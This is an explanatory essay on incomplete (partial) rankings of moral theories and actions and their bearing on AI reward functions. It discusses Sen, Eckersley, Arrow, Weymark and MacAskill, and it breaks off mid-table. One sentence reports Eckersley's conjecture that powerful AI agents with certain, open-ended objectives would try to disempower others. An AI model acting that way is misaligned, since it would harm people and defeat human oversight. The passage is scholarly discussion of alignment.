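# Aligning AI when moral theories can be ranked only partially

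## What a partial ranking is and why it matters for AI

A partial ranking is a consistent ranking that leaves some pairs of items unranked. Mathematicians call it a partial order. For example, a job with better pay and shorter hours than another ranks above it, but if one job has better pay and the other has shorter hours, the two may be unranked. Philosophers and decision theorists use partial rankings when some options are clearly worse than others but the options can't all be put in order from best to worst. This matters for artificial intelligence because engineers usually give an AI system its aims as a score, which ranks every option against every other.

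Suppose a hospital asks an AI system for advice on treating unconscious emergency patients. Under policy A, doctors start a new treatment at once, which saves more lives. Under policy B, they first try to reach a relative, which respects consent better but saves fewer lives. Policy A+ is the same as A, except that patients go home half a day sooner on average, so it is slightly but clearly better than A. Now suppose that, after careful reflection and with all the facts known, we rank A neither above nor below B, and A+ neither above nor below B.

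The hospital's ranking then contains one comparison, A+ over A, and two gaps, which are pairs of incomparable options. Two options are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good. The ranking is still consistent in the sense of being transitive, which means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

An option is best when it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal when no other available option beats it. A is neither, because A+ beats it. Nothing beats A+ or B, so both are maximal. But neither is at least as good as the other, so the hospital has two maximal policies and no best one. In a complete ranking, every maximal option is also best, because an option that nothing beats is at least as good as all the rest. This is probably why everyday speech has one word for both.

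The economist Amartya Sen built an account of rational choice on the difference. His *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) drew attention to decisions that people must take even if they have not finished judging the options. The hospital faces such a decision, since patients will arrive tomorrow whatever the ethicists conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) explains that, in Sen's terms, optimising requires an option at least as good as all the others, while maximising requires only an option that is not worse than any other. (Engineers often use "maximise" to mean picking the highest score, which Sen would call optimising.) The hospital cannot optimise, but it can maximise by adopting A+ or B rather than A.

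A completion is a full ranking that keeps every comparison in a partial ranking and fills its gaps. The hospital's ranking has five completions, because B can go above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. A+ and B each rank first in some of these, but A never does, because all five keep A+ above A.

### The small-improvement test

The small-improvement test distinguishes a gap between A and B from a tie.

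1. Compare A with B. Neither is better.
2. Improve A slightly, to get A+. A+ is better than A.
3. Compare A+ with B. A+ is still not better than B.
4. Now suppose that A and B were equally good. Anything better than one of two equals is better than the other, so A+ would be better than B. That contradicts step 3, so A and B are not equal.

The same reasoning applies to A+ and B. A+ is better than A, so if A+ and B were equal, B would also be better than A, which step 1 rules out.

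The argument was in use before it had its name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a hint of it in Leonard Savage's 1954 work and a version in a 1958 paper by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later gave the well-known example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still does not seem better than the musical one.

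The test relies on the fact that if two options are equal, any improvement to one makes it better than the other. Suppose versions of A are arranged in a line, each saving slightly more lives than the last, while B stays fixed. B is clearly better than the first version, and the last, which saves thousands more lives, is clearly better than B. John Broome used a line like this to define the difference between equal and unranked options. If exactly one version is neither better nor worse than B, it is equal to B. If several are, they cannot all be equal to B, because some are better than others. The hospital judges at least two versions, A and A+, to be neither better nor worse than B.

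Most of the dispute concerns step 3. Philosophers have offered four explanations of such judgements. The first is that a ranking exists but we don't know it. The second is that the word "better" is vague. The third is that the options are strictly incomparable, meaning that no comparative relation holds between them. The last is that they are on a par, which Ruth Chang proposed as a fourth comparative relation besides better, worse and equal.

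Whichever explanation is right, two options are comparable or incomparable only with respect to some standard, as Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*. A is better than B on lives saved but worse on consent. The gap arises when the standard is what the hospital ought to do overall.

The lack of a common unit of measurement doesn't by itself create a gap in the ranking. Lives and consent may have no common unit, a condition that Chang calls incommensurability, but we can still rank many pairs of policies. For example, a policy B− might respect consent very slightly better than A but let thousands more patients die. A is better than B−, and we can see this without an exchange rate between lives and consent.

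### Ranking theories and ranking actions

Moral philosophers rank both moral theories and actions, and the two rankings are easy to confuse. They rank theories by how coherent they are and how well arguments support them. Someone who adopts a theory then uses it to rank actions.

Suppose theory L ranks policies by lives and health, while theory C ranks them by consent and uses health only to break ties. L-minus is the same as L except that it ignores patients born on a Tuesday. We can know that L is a better theory than L-minus without first solving ethics. The ranking of theories may still have a gap between L and C, even though each theory ranks the hospital's policies completely. L puts A+ first, then A, then B, while C puts B first, then A+, then A.

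Conversely, options can be incomparable even when no one doubts which theory to use. Suppose everyone on the hospital's ethics board accepts the same theory, on which saving lives and respecting consent both matter but no fixed rate converts one into the other. That theory still leaves A+ and B incomparable. Kangyu Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) that hard choices of this sort are a further problem beyond moral uncertainty and moral disagreement, and can remain after someone has dealt properly with both.

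A gap between theories also does not automatically carry over to actions. L and C may be incomparable in merit and still agree that A+ is better than A. The distinction matters to a designer because further argument about ethics might one day settle how L compares with C, but it would not close a gap in the correct theory's own ranking.

### Why a reward function leaves no gaps

In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error, engineers express the goal as a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes. Write r(A) for the number assigned to policy A, and let a higher number mean "better" and the same number mean "equally good". The hospital judges A+ better than A, so r(A+) > r(A). It judges neither A nor A+ to be better or worse than B, so r(A) = r(B) and r(A+) = r(B). It follows that r(A+) = r(A), which contradicts the first requirement. No choice of numbers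 can therefore reproduce all three judgements, and a reward function can at most encode one of the five completions.

The reward hypothesis holds that maximising a sum of rewards can capture any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out which conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. The first is completeness, which requires that preferences rank one option above the other, or rank the two equally, for every pair of options. The paper also notes that Robert Aumann had developed a theory without this requirement in 1962. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) concludes that a reward function can therefore encode only goals that make every pair of options comparable.

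The stock example in this literature is justice and mercy, which *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) repeats, citing Chang. The example is not ideal, because Chang uses it to show that two values can lack a common unit and still be comparable in a given respect. Completeness, by contrast, rules out a gap in the ranking of particular outcomes, like the one between A and B.

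Human preferences seem to contain such gaps. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites two experimental papers, by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti, as evidence that people actually have incomplete preferences. It concludes that utility functions (the economist's counterpart of reward functions) at best approximate what people want.

The approximation may do little harm in a single decision, since a system that follows any completion of the hospital's ranking will recommend A+ or B, and both are maximal. The problem appears when the options change. Suppose the system scores A and B at 70 each, and the earlier discharge raises A+ to 70.1. Half a day in bed then decides the choice against consent, although on the hospital's own judgements it should not settle the choice between A+ and B. And because A+ simply scores higher, the hospital gets no indication that B was just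 as defensible.

Training today's language models relies on similar comparisons. A model produces two answers and a person picks one. Engineers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second system that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then use its scores to adjust the first model. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the person must always choose and cannot report that the answers are incomparable. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that reward models have to assign scores, which developers also use to compare responses beyond the training data. Chang put the complaint more simply in a talk summarised in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, saying that a machine asked whether A or B is better will pick A, pick B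 or call them equal.

The argument from numbers applies directly only where a system scores the policies themselves. A language model's reward model scores replies instead. Wang grants that language models can tell a user that a choice is hard, and a reward model could well give that reply a high score. Its ranking of replies can be complete even if the top reply reports a gap in the ranking of policies.

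Some systems keep several objectives separate instead of combining them into a single score. They discard only dominated options, meaning options that some rival at least matches on every objective and beats on at least one. Wang describes a real example similar to the hospital case. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for allocating donated livers in the United States and recorded outcomes such as total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance each organ travelled. They identified the dominated policies and left policymakers to choose among the others.

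This is closer to a partial ranking, but it leaves gaps between options that can be ranked. The policy B− from earlier is undominated because it does slightly better than A on consent, yet it is plainly worse. Two undominated options may also be exactly equal. As Wang points out, the method therefore cannot distinguish a gap from a tie or a clear preference. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) adds that the method only postpones the decision, because to act, the system has to select one option by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary tie-break or by asking a person. That is true of any partial ranking, but the method still narrows the choice by removing A and keeping A+ and B.

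### Eckersley's early proposal

The case for giving AI systems partial rankings goes back at least to a poster that Peter Eckersley presented at a machine-learning conference in 2017. The full paper, *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley 2019), starts from impossibility theorems in population ethics, which show that no complete ranking of possible populations can satisfy every one of a small set of strong moral intuitions. Any system that uses a strict objective function to make high-stakes decisions about lives must therefore violate at least one of them. Eckersley's examples included software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. On this argument, learning the objective from human feedback would not help if the system still learns a complete ranking.

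The first of Eckersley's two proposed replacements is a partially ordered objective, which can return "better", "worse", "equal" or "incommensurate" for a pair of outcomes. The theorems work by building a cycle, in which one intuition ranks the second outcome at least as high as the first, another ranks the third at least as high as the second, and so on back to the start. Breaking the cycle requires leaving at least two links unranked, because if only one were unranked, transitivity through the remaining links would rank that pair anyway.

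The second replacement is an uncertain objective, which gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proved that if the cycle has n links, then for at least one link the probability of breaking it must be 1/n or more, because every complete ranking breaks at least one link and so the probabilities add up to at least 1. With a cycle of four intuitions, the system must give at least one of them a 25 per cent or greater chance of being violated.

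Probabilities over complete rankings suit someone who thinks that a correct complete ranking exists but nobody knows it, while a partial order can also represent a gap that no further knowledge would fill. Eckersley argued that probabilities are more flexible because a partial order leaves an agent "torn and unable to act" at a gap. Sen's distinction shows that this is too strong, since an agent can always choose a maximal option. Deciding which maximal option to choose is harder. Eckersley listed several strategies, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better action, but called none of them ideal.

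Eckersley concluded that a complete ranking is an ethical "type error" in a high-stakes system, the wrong kind of object for the job. The theorems alone do not establish this, because a designer could keep the complete ranking and give up one of the intuitions, as some population ethicists do. Eckersley replied that building such a choice into a system would be irresponsible while people disagree so widely about which intuition to give up. That reply is a judgement about caution and consensus, and a reader may accept the mathematics without it. Eckersley also conjectured, without proof, that powerful agents whose objectives are certain and open-ended would nearly always try to disempower others, and that agents with uncertain objectives mostly would not.

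Later work applies the argument to ordinary preference data instead of population ethics. Benavoli and colleagues study a model in which an assistant learns what a person wants from the person's choices and can act, defer or do nothing. They prove that when the person is not perfectly rational, the assistant remains under human supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what the person wants. They then show that a person forced to choose repeatedly between two incomparable options may choose one today and the other tomorrow, and that an assistant that assumes complete preferences will attribute the reversal to irrationality. They drop the assumption that preferences are complete to extend their results to such a person.

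## How one moral theory can beat another when none is best

Philosophers judge a moral theory by several standards. A good theory fits our considered judgements, the moral convictions we keep after careful thought. It is consistent, so it never both requires and forbids the same act. It decides many cases, and it is simple, relying on few principles and making no arbitrary exceptions. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, gave a similar list for scientific theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.

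One theory dominates another when it does at least as well on every standard and better on at least one. In the hospital example, theory L dominates L-minus, which ignores patients born on a Tuesday. L-minus conflicts with the firm judgement that a patient's day of birth is irrelevant, needs an extra exception, and decides no more cases than L.

### Four theories and three standards

Suppose four theories are all consistent, so they differ only on the other three standards. Each theory has a score on each standard, and higher is better.

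| Theory | Fit with judgements | Cases decided | Simplicity | Total, equal weights | Total, cases decided counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Q | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| R | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

P beats R and S on fit with our judgements, simplicity and the number of cases it decides. Q also dominates R and S, although it only matches R on simplicity and S on fit. Neither P nor Q dominates the other, because P fits our judgements better and is simpler, while Q decides more cases. Since no theory dominates either of them, both are maximal, but neither is best.

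Changing the weights can reverse the order of P and Q, as the two totals show, but it never puts R or S ahead of both P and Q. To see why, let f, c and s be the weights on fit, cases decided and simplicity. None is negative, and they add up to 1.

- P's lead over Q is f − 2c + 2s.
- P's lead over R is 2f + c + 2s.
- P's lead over S is f + c + 3s.

P is ahead of Q whenever c is below one third, Q is ahead whenever c is above one half, and in between the result depends on how f and s divide the remaining weight. The formulas for P's leads over R and S contain no minus signs, so P is ahead of both under every weighting.

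A verdict about moral theories can therefore be "near-objective" in the sense that it holds under every admissible weighting of the standards, meaning every weighting that reason does not rule out. Two philosophers who accept the scores must both reject R and S, even if they disagree completely about which standard matters most. The verdict is not fully objective because it still depends on the scores and the list of standards. Dominance guarantees a near-objective verdict but is not required for one. If we had good reason to give the "cases decided" standard less than a third of the weight, P would beat Q under every admissible weighting without dominating it.

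*Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* uses the same reasoning to explain how scientists with different priorities can settle on one theory. On this account, Newton's physics was better than Cartesian physics on every virtue, so physicists could choose it without agreeing on how much simplicity mattered. One objection is that this is a truism, because a theory that is better on every virtue is obviously better overall. The paper replies that the truism is only about the virtues, while the paper is explaining how scientists can weigh them very differently and still converge. It also concedes that many contests are less clear. Copernicus's system had advantages over Ptolemy's, but it conflicted with the physics of the day and was arguably no simpler in quantitative terms.

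The leading moral theories don't seem to dominate one another, which makes them more like the theories of Copernicus and Ptolemy than those of Newton and Descartes. But dominance can still rule out weaker theories when it can't identify a best one.

### Why ethics may have no best theory

The example has no best theory because its numbers were chosen that way. A reason to expect the same in real ethics comes from population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. Eckersley sets out a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius with four conditions, each of which holds other things being equal:

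- **Quality.** At least one perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any high, middle and low levels of welfare, and any group at the high level. Some larger group at the low level exists such that it would be at least as good for everyone in both groups to have the middle level instead.
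- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
- **Dominance Addition.** Raising the welfare of everyone in a population and adding people with positive welfare does not make it worse.

No complete, transitive ranking of populations can satisfy all four. Suppose that level 100 is very high welfare, levels 1, 2 and 3 are very low but positive, and a million people at level 100 are enough for Quality. We can then compare four worlds.

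1. A million people live at level 100.
2. The same million live at level 101, and 99 million others live at level 1.
3. All 100 million live at level 2.
4. All 100 million live at level 3.

By Dominance Addition, world 2 is no worse than world 1. By Inequality Aversion, world 3 is at least as good as world 2. (If 99 million extra people were too few for this step, a larger number would be enough.) By Egalitarian Dominance, world 4 is better than world 3. If the ranking is complete, world 4 is therefore better than world 1, but Quality requires world 1 to be at least as good as world 4.

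Two familiar theories each avoid the contradiction by violating a judgement that the other satisfies. A theory that adds up welfare gives the worlds 100, 200, 200 and 300 million points, so it ranks world 4 first and violates Quality. A theory that averages welfare gives them 100, 2, 2 and 3 points, so it ranks world 2 far below world 1 and violates Dominance Addition.

This does not prove that no theory is best, because one violation may be much easier to accept than another. The adding-up theory implies what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion: for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Thornley (2021), discussing *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, allows that a theory with this implication can still be satisfactory. Arrhenius (2011) anticipates this reply in *The impossibility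 of a satisfactory population ethics* and proves another theorem, which replaces the ban on the Repugnant Conclusion with a weaker and more compelling condition. Arrhenius also shows, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, that giving up transitivity does not avoid the problem.

A more promising reply is to challenge Inequality Aversion. That condition loses much of its appeal if no finite series of slight losses leads from a wonderful life to a poor one, because then no number of small gains for the badly off need make up for the loss of the wonderful lives. The drawback is that the scale of welfare must then have a sharp break somewhere.

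A partial ranking can satisfy weaker versions of all four conditions, in which "not worse than" replaces "at least as good as". For example, a ranking that contains only the comparisons required by Egalitarian Dominance would satisfy them. But it could not compare populations of different sizes, which is most of what population ethics is for. Allowing gaps in the ranking also does not avoid every impossibility theorem, since Thornley notes that the one in that paper does not assume completeness.

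AI researcher Richard Ngo gives a more general reason to doubt that a best theory exists. Ngo's thesis of moral indefinability is that no ethical theory both gives acceptable answers to all moral dilemmas and has the virtues we currently want in a theory, such as simplicity, precision and freedom from arbitrariness. Human ethics evolved under sometimes conflicting pressures as a set of intuitive responses to familiar situations. Principles built from those responses may not give consistent answers to dilemmas with much greater scale or much starker trade-offs. Many of our concepts also lack exact boundaries. We can't say precisely what counts as alive, and Ngo doubts we will find precise criteria for contentment, which a theory of welfare might depend on.

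If Ngo is right, theories can fit our intuitions better only by losing some other virtue. For example, a theory might apply one set of principles when fewer than some number of lives are at stake and a different set above that number. It would match more of our intuitions, but only by using an arbitrary threshold. The simpler theory would then relate to the better-fitting one as P does to Q.

The evolutionary part of the argument can also support the opposite conclusion. If conflicting pressures produced our intuitions, perhaps we should trust them less and keep a simple theory when the two clash. Others hope that idealised versions of ourselves would resolve the conflicts after long reflection. Ngo replies that there is no single correct way to idealise a person, and that different ways could lead to very different ethical beliefs. Ngo still thinks that utilitarianism points in the right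 direction, even if nobody can define its goal precisely, and does not conclude that all theories are equally good.

### Arrow's theorem and the choice of theories

Could a formula combine the standards into a complete ranking of theories? Kuhn argued that science has no neutral algorithm for choosing theories, because scientists can reasonably give different weights to the same standards. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that "no algorithm" could mean two things. Kuhn meant that many algorithms are acceptable and there is no way to single one out, but the phrase could also mean that no algorithm is acceptable.

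Okasha reaches this second possibility through a theorem about voting that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Each standard plays the part of a voter, and the theories are the candidates. By the standard of simplicity, for instance, P comes first, Q and R tie for second, and S comes last. A theory choice rule takes one such ranking from each standard and returns an overall ranking that is complete and transitive. Arrow's conditions then become the following:

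- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works however the standards rank the theories.
- **Weak Pareto.** If one theory ranks above another on every standard, it ranks above it overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall ranking of two theories depends only on how the standards rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single standard is such that whenever one theory beats another on it, that theory also wins overall.

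With three or more theories, no rule satisfies all four. Majority voting, a natural rule to try, can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. P beats Q on two of the three standards, fit and simplicity. If a theory T scores 2 for fit, 3 for cases decided and 5 for simplicity, then Q beats T on fit and cases decided, and T beats P on cases decided and simplicity.

One way to rank theories is to let a single standard decide whenever it favours one theory over another. Okasha considers an empiricist who always prefers the theory that fits the data better and uses simplicity only to break ties. But data contain errors, so a theory that fits them perfectly may have fitted the errors too. Considered moral judgements surely contain errors as well, so fit with those judgements is a poor choice for the deciding standard in ethics.

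Okasha prefers a remedy that Sen devised for voting. Arrow's rule uses only the order of the theories on each standard, not how far apart they are. The impossibility remains if we know the distances on each standard separately, but disappears if we can also compare the standards with one another. In science, for example, a Bayesian multiplies a theory's prior probability by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. This treats the two quantities as comparable numbers and meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain.

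The totals in the table use the same remedy, since they trade a point of fit against a point of simplicity. But once such trades are possible, many rules become acceptable, and Arrow's conditions don't determine which one to use. Okasha says of science that escaping Arrow's problem brings back Kuhn's. A moral theorist likewise needs meaningful scores to compute a total at all, and then still has to find the right weights.

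Critics of the analogy have disputed both the impossibility and Sen's remedy for it. Michael Morreau argued that the impossibility never arises, because a theory's simplicity is part of what the theory is. If P is simpler than Q, it could not have been less simple, so a rule need not handle that case and the unrestricted domain condition is too strong. Jacob Stegenga accepted the threat but doubted that scientists can often compare standards well enough to avoid it. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) agrees with Stegenga that Sen's remedy works only in some cases, and says Morreau's claim about simplicity seems right at first sight. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Okasha accepts Morreau's criticism but doubts that it also defeats versions of the theorem with weaker domain assumptions.

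Morreau's point applies only partly to ethics. A moral theory's simplicity and the cases it decides are fixed, but its fit with our judgements changes when those judgements do. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* avoids the impossibility result in another way, by grading theories in terms that apply across standards. Such grades require less precision than numerical scores, but someone still has to decide when a theory's simplicity and its accuracy deserve the same grade.

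### What dropping completeness buys

Arrow's theorem requires the overall ranking to be complete. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, worked out what happens if it may have gaps but must still be transitive. The result concerns voters, but it applies to standards in the same way. It assumes at least three theories and a finite number of standards, each of which ranks all the theories completely. The rule must satisfy unrestricted domain, weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under these assumptions there is exactly one group of standards, which Weymark calls an oligarchy, with the following powers:

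- If x ranks above y on every standard in the group, x is better than y overall.
- If x ranks above y on any standard in the group, y is not at least as good as x overall.

When two standards in the oligarchy disagree about which of two theories is better, neither theory counts as at least as good as the other, so the pair stays unranked. A dictator is an oligarchy with one member.

The proof starts from the smallest group of standards whose agreement always settles a comparison. Suppose that theory x ranks above theory y on some standard in this group, but y is still at least as good as x overall. Let a third theory, w, rank below x on every standard in the group. Let w also rank above y on every standard outside the group and on those within it that favour x over y, but below y on the group's remaining standards. The whole group favours x over w, so x is better than w overall, and by transitivity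 so is y. But only the group's remaining standards favour y over w, and every other standard favours w over y. Weymark shows that if a group prevails once when every other standard disagrees, its agreement settles every comparison. The remaining standards would then form a smaller group whose agreement always settles a comparison, which contradicts the assumption that the original group was the smallest.

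Dropping completeness does not by itself ensure that every standard affects the overall ranking, because an oligarchy can exclude some standards. Weymark therefore adds anonymity, which requires the rule to treat all standards alike and so puts all of them in the oligarchy. He also replaces weak Pareto with strong Pareto, which requires x to be at least as good as y overall if x ranks at least as high on every standard, and better if x also ranks higher on at least one. With these changes, the only remaining rule is dominance, under which x is at least as good as y exactly when x ranks at least as high on every standard.

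This is a strong argument for dominance when we know only how the theories rank on each standard. But it assumes unrestricted domain, so anyone who accepts Morreau's objection to Arrow can raise it here too. It also assumes that each standard gives a complete ranking of the theories. Okasha notes that scope may not, because two theories can cover different ground without either covering more. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences* shows that, under certain conditions, Arrow's result still holds when rankings may be incomplete.

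Weymark compares this rule with an older one that keeps completeness but weakens transitivity. Under the older rule, theories are equally good whenever the standards disagree about them, so P and Q tie. If P's simplicity score rises from 4 to 5, the improved theory, P+, is better than P but still ties with Q. But if P and Q were really equal, P+ would be better than Q, by the reasoning of the small-improvement test. Leaving P and Q unranked avoids this problem.

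Dominance often fails to rank two theories, however. Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. P and Q are already incomparable with three standards, and each added standard could make another pair incomparable by ranking it in the opposite order from the others. Limiting which weightings are allowed can make some of these pairs comparable, but only if scores on different standards are comparable enough to weigh against each other.

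### Comparing without an ideal

We can call P better than R without knowing what the best moral theory would be. Sen (2008), in *The Idea of Justice*, argues similarly that political philosophers need not begin by describing a perfectly just society, as many do. We can judge a Picasso against a Dalí without identifying the perfect picture, and knowing that Everest is the world's highest mountain doesn't help us compare Kilimanjaro with Mount McKinley.

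Knowing the ideal would not be enough either. Suppose a perfect moral theory would score 5 on all three standards. P falls short of it by 1, 3 and 1 points, and Q by 2, 1 and 3. To say which is closer, we would need to weigh the shortfalls, which is the same problem we had in comparing P with Q directly. Sen makes this point about justice, where societies can depart from the ideal by violating different liberties or by distributing goods unfairly. He adds that comparing alternatives in pairs need not lead to a best one, although it will if there are finitely many alternatives and the ranking is complete and transitive.

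Critics reply that Sen's method works only in cases where we hardly need a method. Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, agrees that we can condemn arbitrary arrest without a picture of perfect justice, but says that we need no theory at all to do so. On her account, theories are for harder questions, such as whether a society that arbitrarily arrests some citizens is more or less unjust than one that leaves some in destitution. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) likewise argues that the theorising which guides action depends on ideal theory. It counts Sen's comparisons as part of this theorising, along with other questions such as how to weigh different principles and whether to sacrifice one generation for those that follow.

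These objections show that we need principles to compare theories. Ranking P above R requires standards such as fit and simplicity, but we don't need to know which theory does best on them. Valentini is right about hard cases such as P and Q, which Sen's method does not rank. Sen accepts this, since he expects some gaps to remain even with full information.

### Objections to the picture

Adding a standard can stop one theory from dominating another. If moral theories are also judged on how easy they are to explain to the public, and R scores 5 while P, Q and S score 2, then R is no longer dominated. Splitting an old standard can have the same effect. Kuhn observed that Copernicus's theory used more economical mathematics than Ptolemy's but was just as laborious to calculate with, so "simplicity" had to be treated as two standards. Since almost any theory does well on some standard, a defender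 could probably rescue R or S by adding more.

The near-objective verdict is harder to overturn than dominance. P still beats R as long as the new standard, ease of explanation, has less than a quarter of the total weight, however the other three standards divide the rest. Someone defending R must therefore argue both that ease of explanation is relevant and that it deserves at least a quarter of the weight. A standard made up for the purpose, such as leniency towards people who ignore patients born on a Tuesday, would be hard to defend even as relevant.

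Removing a standard changes the ranking much less. Some philosophers distrust intuitions and would not count fit, but P and Q still dominate R and S on the other two standards. The same is true if we drop cases decided or simplicity instead. The ranking of P and Q is more sensitive, because P dominates Q if we drop the standard of cases decided. That standard is open to question, because if some moral questions have no answer, a theory that answers all of them must be wrong about some.

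Someone still has to choose the standards. Valentini raises this problem for Sen, who hopes to settle questions of justice through open discussion. If the discussion admits every view, it will include some that can't be reconciled, such as the view that women are inferior to men. Excluding such views already assumes moral equality. Similarly, a verdict against the moral theory R depends on a list of standards, and people who reject the list have no reason to accept the verdict. But agreeing on a list takes less than agreeing on a complete moral theory, or even on how to weight the standards, so people who disagree about both may still share a list.

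Finally, a moral realist, who holds that moral questions have answers independent of what anyone thinks, may say that we cannot rank P and Q only because we do not know which is true. One may be true and the other false, but the standards measure how well our reasons support a theory, which can leave the two unranked even if one is true. For the same reason, P's dominance over R shows that we have less reason to believe R than P on the standards we accept, but it does not prove that R is false.

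The realist's view affects what we should do next, because if the gap is ignorance, more argument or better evidence might close it. If moral claims are more like tastes, a possibility Ngo raises, there may be nothing left to discover. We can't use the small-improvement test to decide between these explanations, because someone who doesn't know how P compares with Q usually still won't know after P is slightly improved.

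## From disagreeing theories to a ranking of actions

Even when no moral theory is best, the theories that remain after comparison may agree about some actions. In the hospital example, theories L and C disagree about where to rank B, but both rank A+ above A. If these are the only theories we take seriously, we can rank A+ above A and leave B unranked relative to both.

The problem is harder when we believe some theories more than others, or when the theories themselves leave some actions unranked. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty use "credence" for a person's degree of belief in a theory and "choiceworthiness" for how strongly a theory supports an action. They ask how to use both to rank actions.

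### When to discard a theory

Discarding dominated theories before ranking actions can change the ranking. William MacAskill's *Normative Uncertainty* (2014) describes a diner, Jane, choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. Jane mostly believes that animal welfare has no moral value, which makes the meals equally choiceworthy. But she also finds it plausible that animal welfare matters, which makes the risotto better. It seems clear that Jane ought to choose the risotto. Suppose that the theory she mostly believes also dominates the other one on fit, cases decided and simplicity. If Jane discards the dominated theory before ranking the meals, they tie, and she loses her reason to choose the risotto.

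Discarding a theory can also create a ranking. Suppose that P and Q, the two maximal theories from the last section, rank telling a patient the truth above telling a comforting lie, while the dominated theory R ranks the lie higher. If we rank two actions only when no theory disagrees, these two stay unranked until we discard R, and then telling the truth ranks higher.

Jane's case suggests keeping dominated theories, because a theory with less support may still be true. The patient's case suggests that such a theory should not have a veto when all the better ones agree. We can respect both points by giving dominated theories a low but nonzero credence and weighting each theory by its credence. The simplest rules for combining theories don't use credences in this way.

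### A rule that goes round in a circle

Jane's reasoning suggests a rule that MacAskill calls Dominance over Theories: A ranks above B overall if some theory we find credible ranks A above B and none ranks B above A. MacAskill attributes a similar rule to Jacob Ross, who argued that we can ignore moral nihilism, the view that no option is better than any other and no two are equally good. Suppose you are 99 per cent sure of nihilism and give the remaining 1 per cent to a theory on which you should steer a runaway trolley to the left. Nihilism gives you no reason to steer right, so under this rule you should steer left.

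The rule fails when several theories have gaps. In MacAskill's counterexample, the leader of a world government must choose between three policies, which we can call Mine, Conserve and Grow.

| Policy | Population and welfare | Average welfare | Total welfare | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 1 billion people at level 4, 1 billion at level 2 | 3 | 6 billion | Moderate |
| Conserve | 2 billion people at level 2 | 2 | 4 billion | None |
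| Grow | 5 billion people at level 2, 5 billion at level 1 | 1.5 | 15 billion | None |

The leader finds three theories credible:

- **A person-affecting theory** compares only populations of the same size and favours the higher average. It ranks Mine above Conserve and leaves Grow unranked against both.
- **An environmentalist theory** values average welfare and the environment but has no way to trade one for the other. It ranks Conserve above Grow, because neither does any damage and Conserve has the higher average. Mine has the highest average and the most damage, so it is unranked against both.
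- **An egalitarian theory** values total welfare and equality but cannot trade them either. It ranks Grow above Mine, because Grow has a larger total and is no less equal. Conserve is perfectly equal but has the smallest total, so it is unranked against both.

For each pair of policies, exactly one theory ranks them and the other two leave them unranked. The rule therefore puts Mine above Conserve, Conserve above Grow, and Grow above Mine. Each policy ranks below another, so none is maximal. Each theory's own ranking is consistent, so the cycle comes from the rule.

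MacAskill also shows that the rule can override a theory you are almost sure of. Suppose you have 99 per cent credence in a theory that ranks Z far above X and leaves Y unranked against both. You give the other 1 per cent to a theory that ranks X slightly above Y and Y slightly above Z. Under the rule, X beats Y and Y beats Z, so a consistent ranking would have to put X above Z. But the theory that ranks Z above X is 99 times as probable as the other, and in MacAskill's version the choice between X and Z matters 100 times as much on that theory.

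In correspondence with MacAskill, Ross suggested a narrower rule that applies only when no credible theory gives any reason against the winning action. This excludes the environmentalist theory's gap between Mine and Conserve, where there are reasons on both sides, but still lets us ignore nihilism, on which there are no reasons at all. MacAskill replies that the 99 per cent case still arises under this rule if we offer the options two at a time. In this version, the theory with 99 per cent credence is person-affecting, and Y contains entirely different people from X and Z, so choosing X over Y or Y over Z makes nobody worse off.

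Ross was also willing to accept cycles. MacAskill thinks cycles are too serious a problem to accept for the sake of a rule that looks plausible only because it resembles a better one. He supports this with a parallel case about three possible people, here called Ann, Ben and Cat.

| Population | Ann's welfare | Ben's welfare | Cat's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | Does not exist | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | Does not exist |
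| Third | Does not exist | 1 | 2 |

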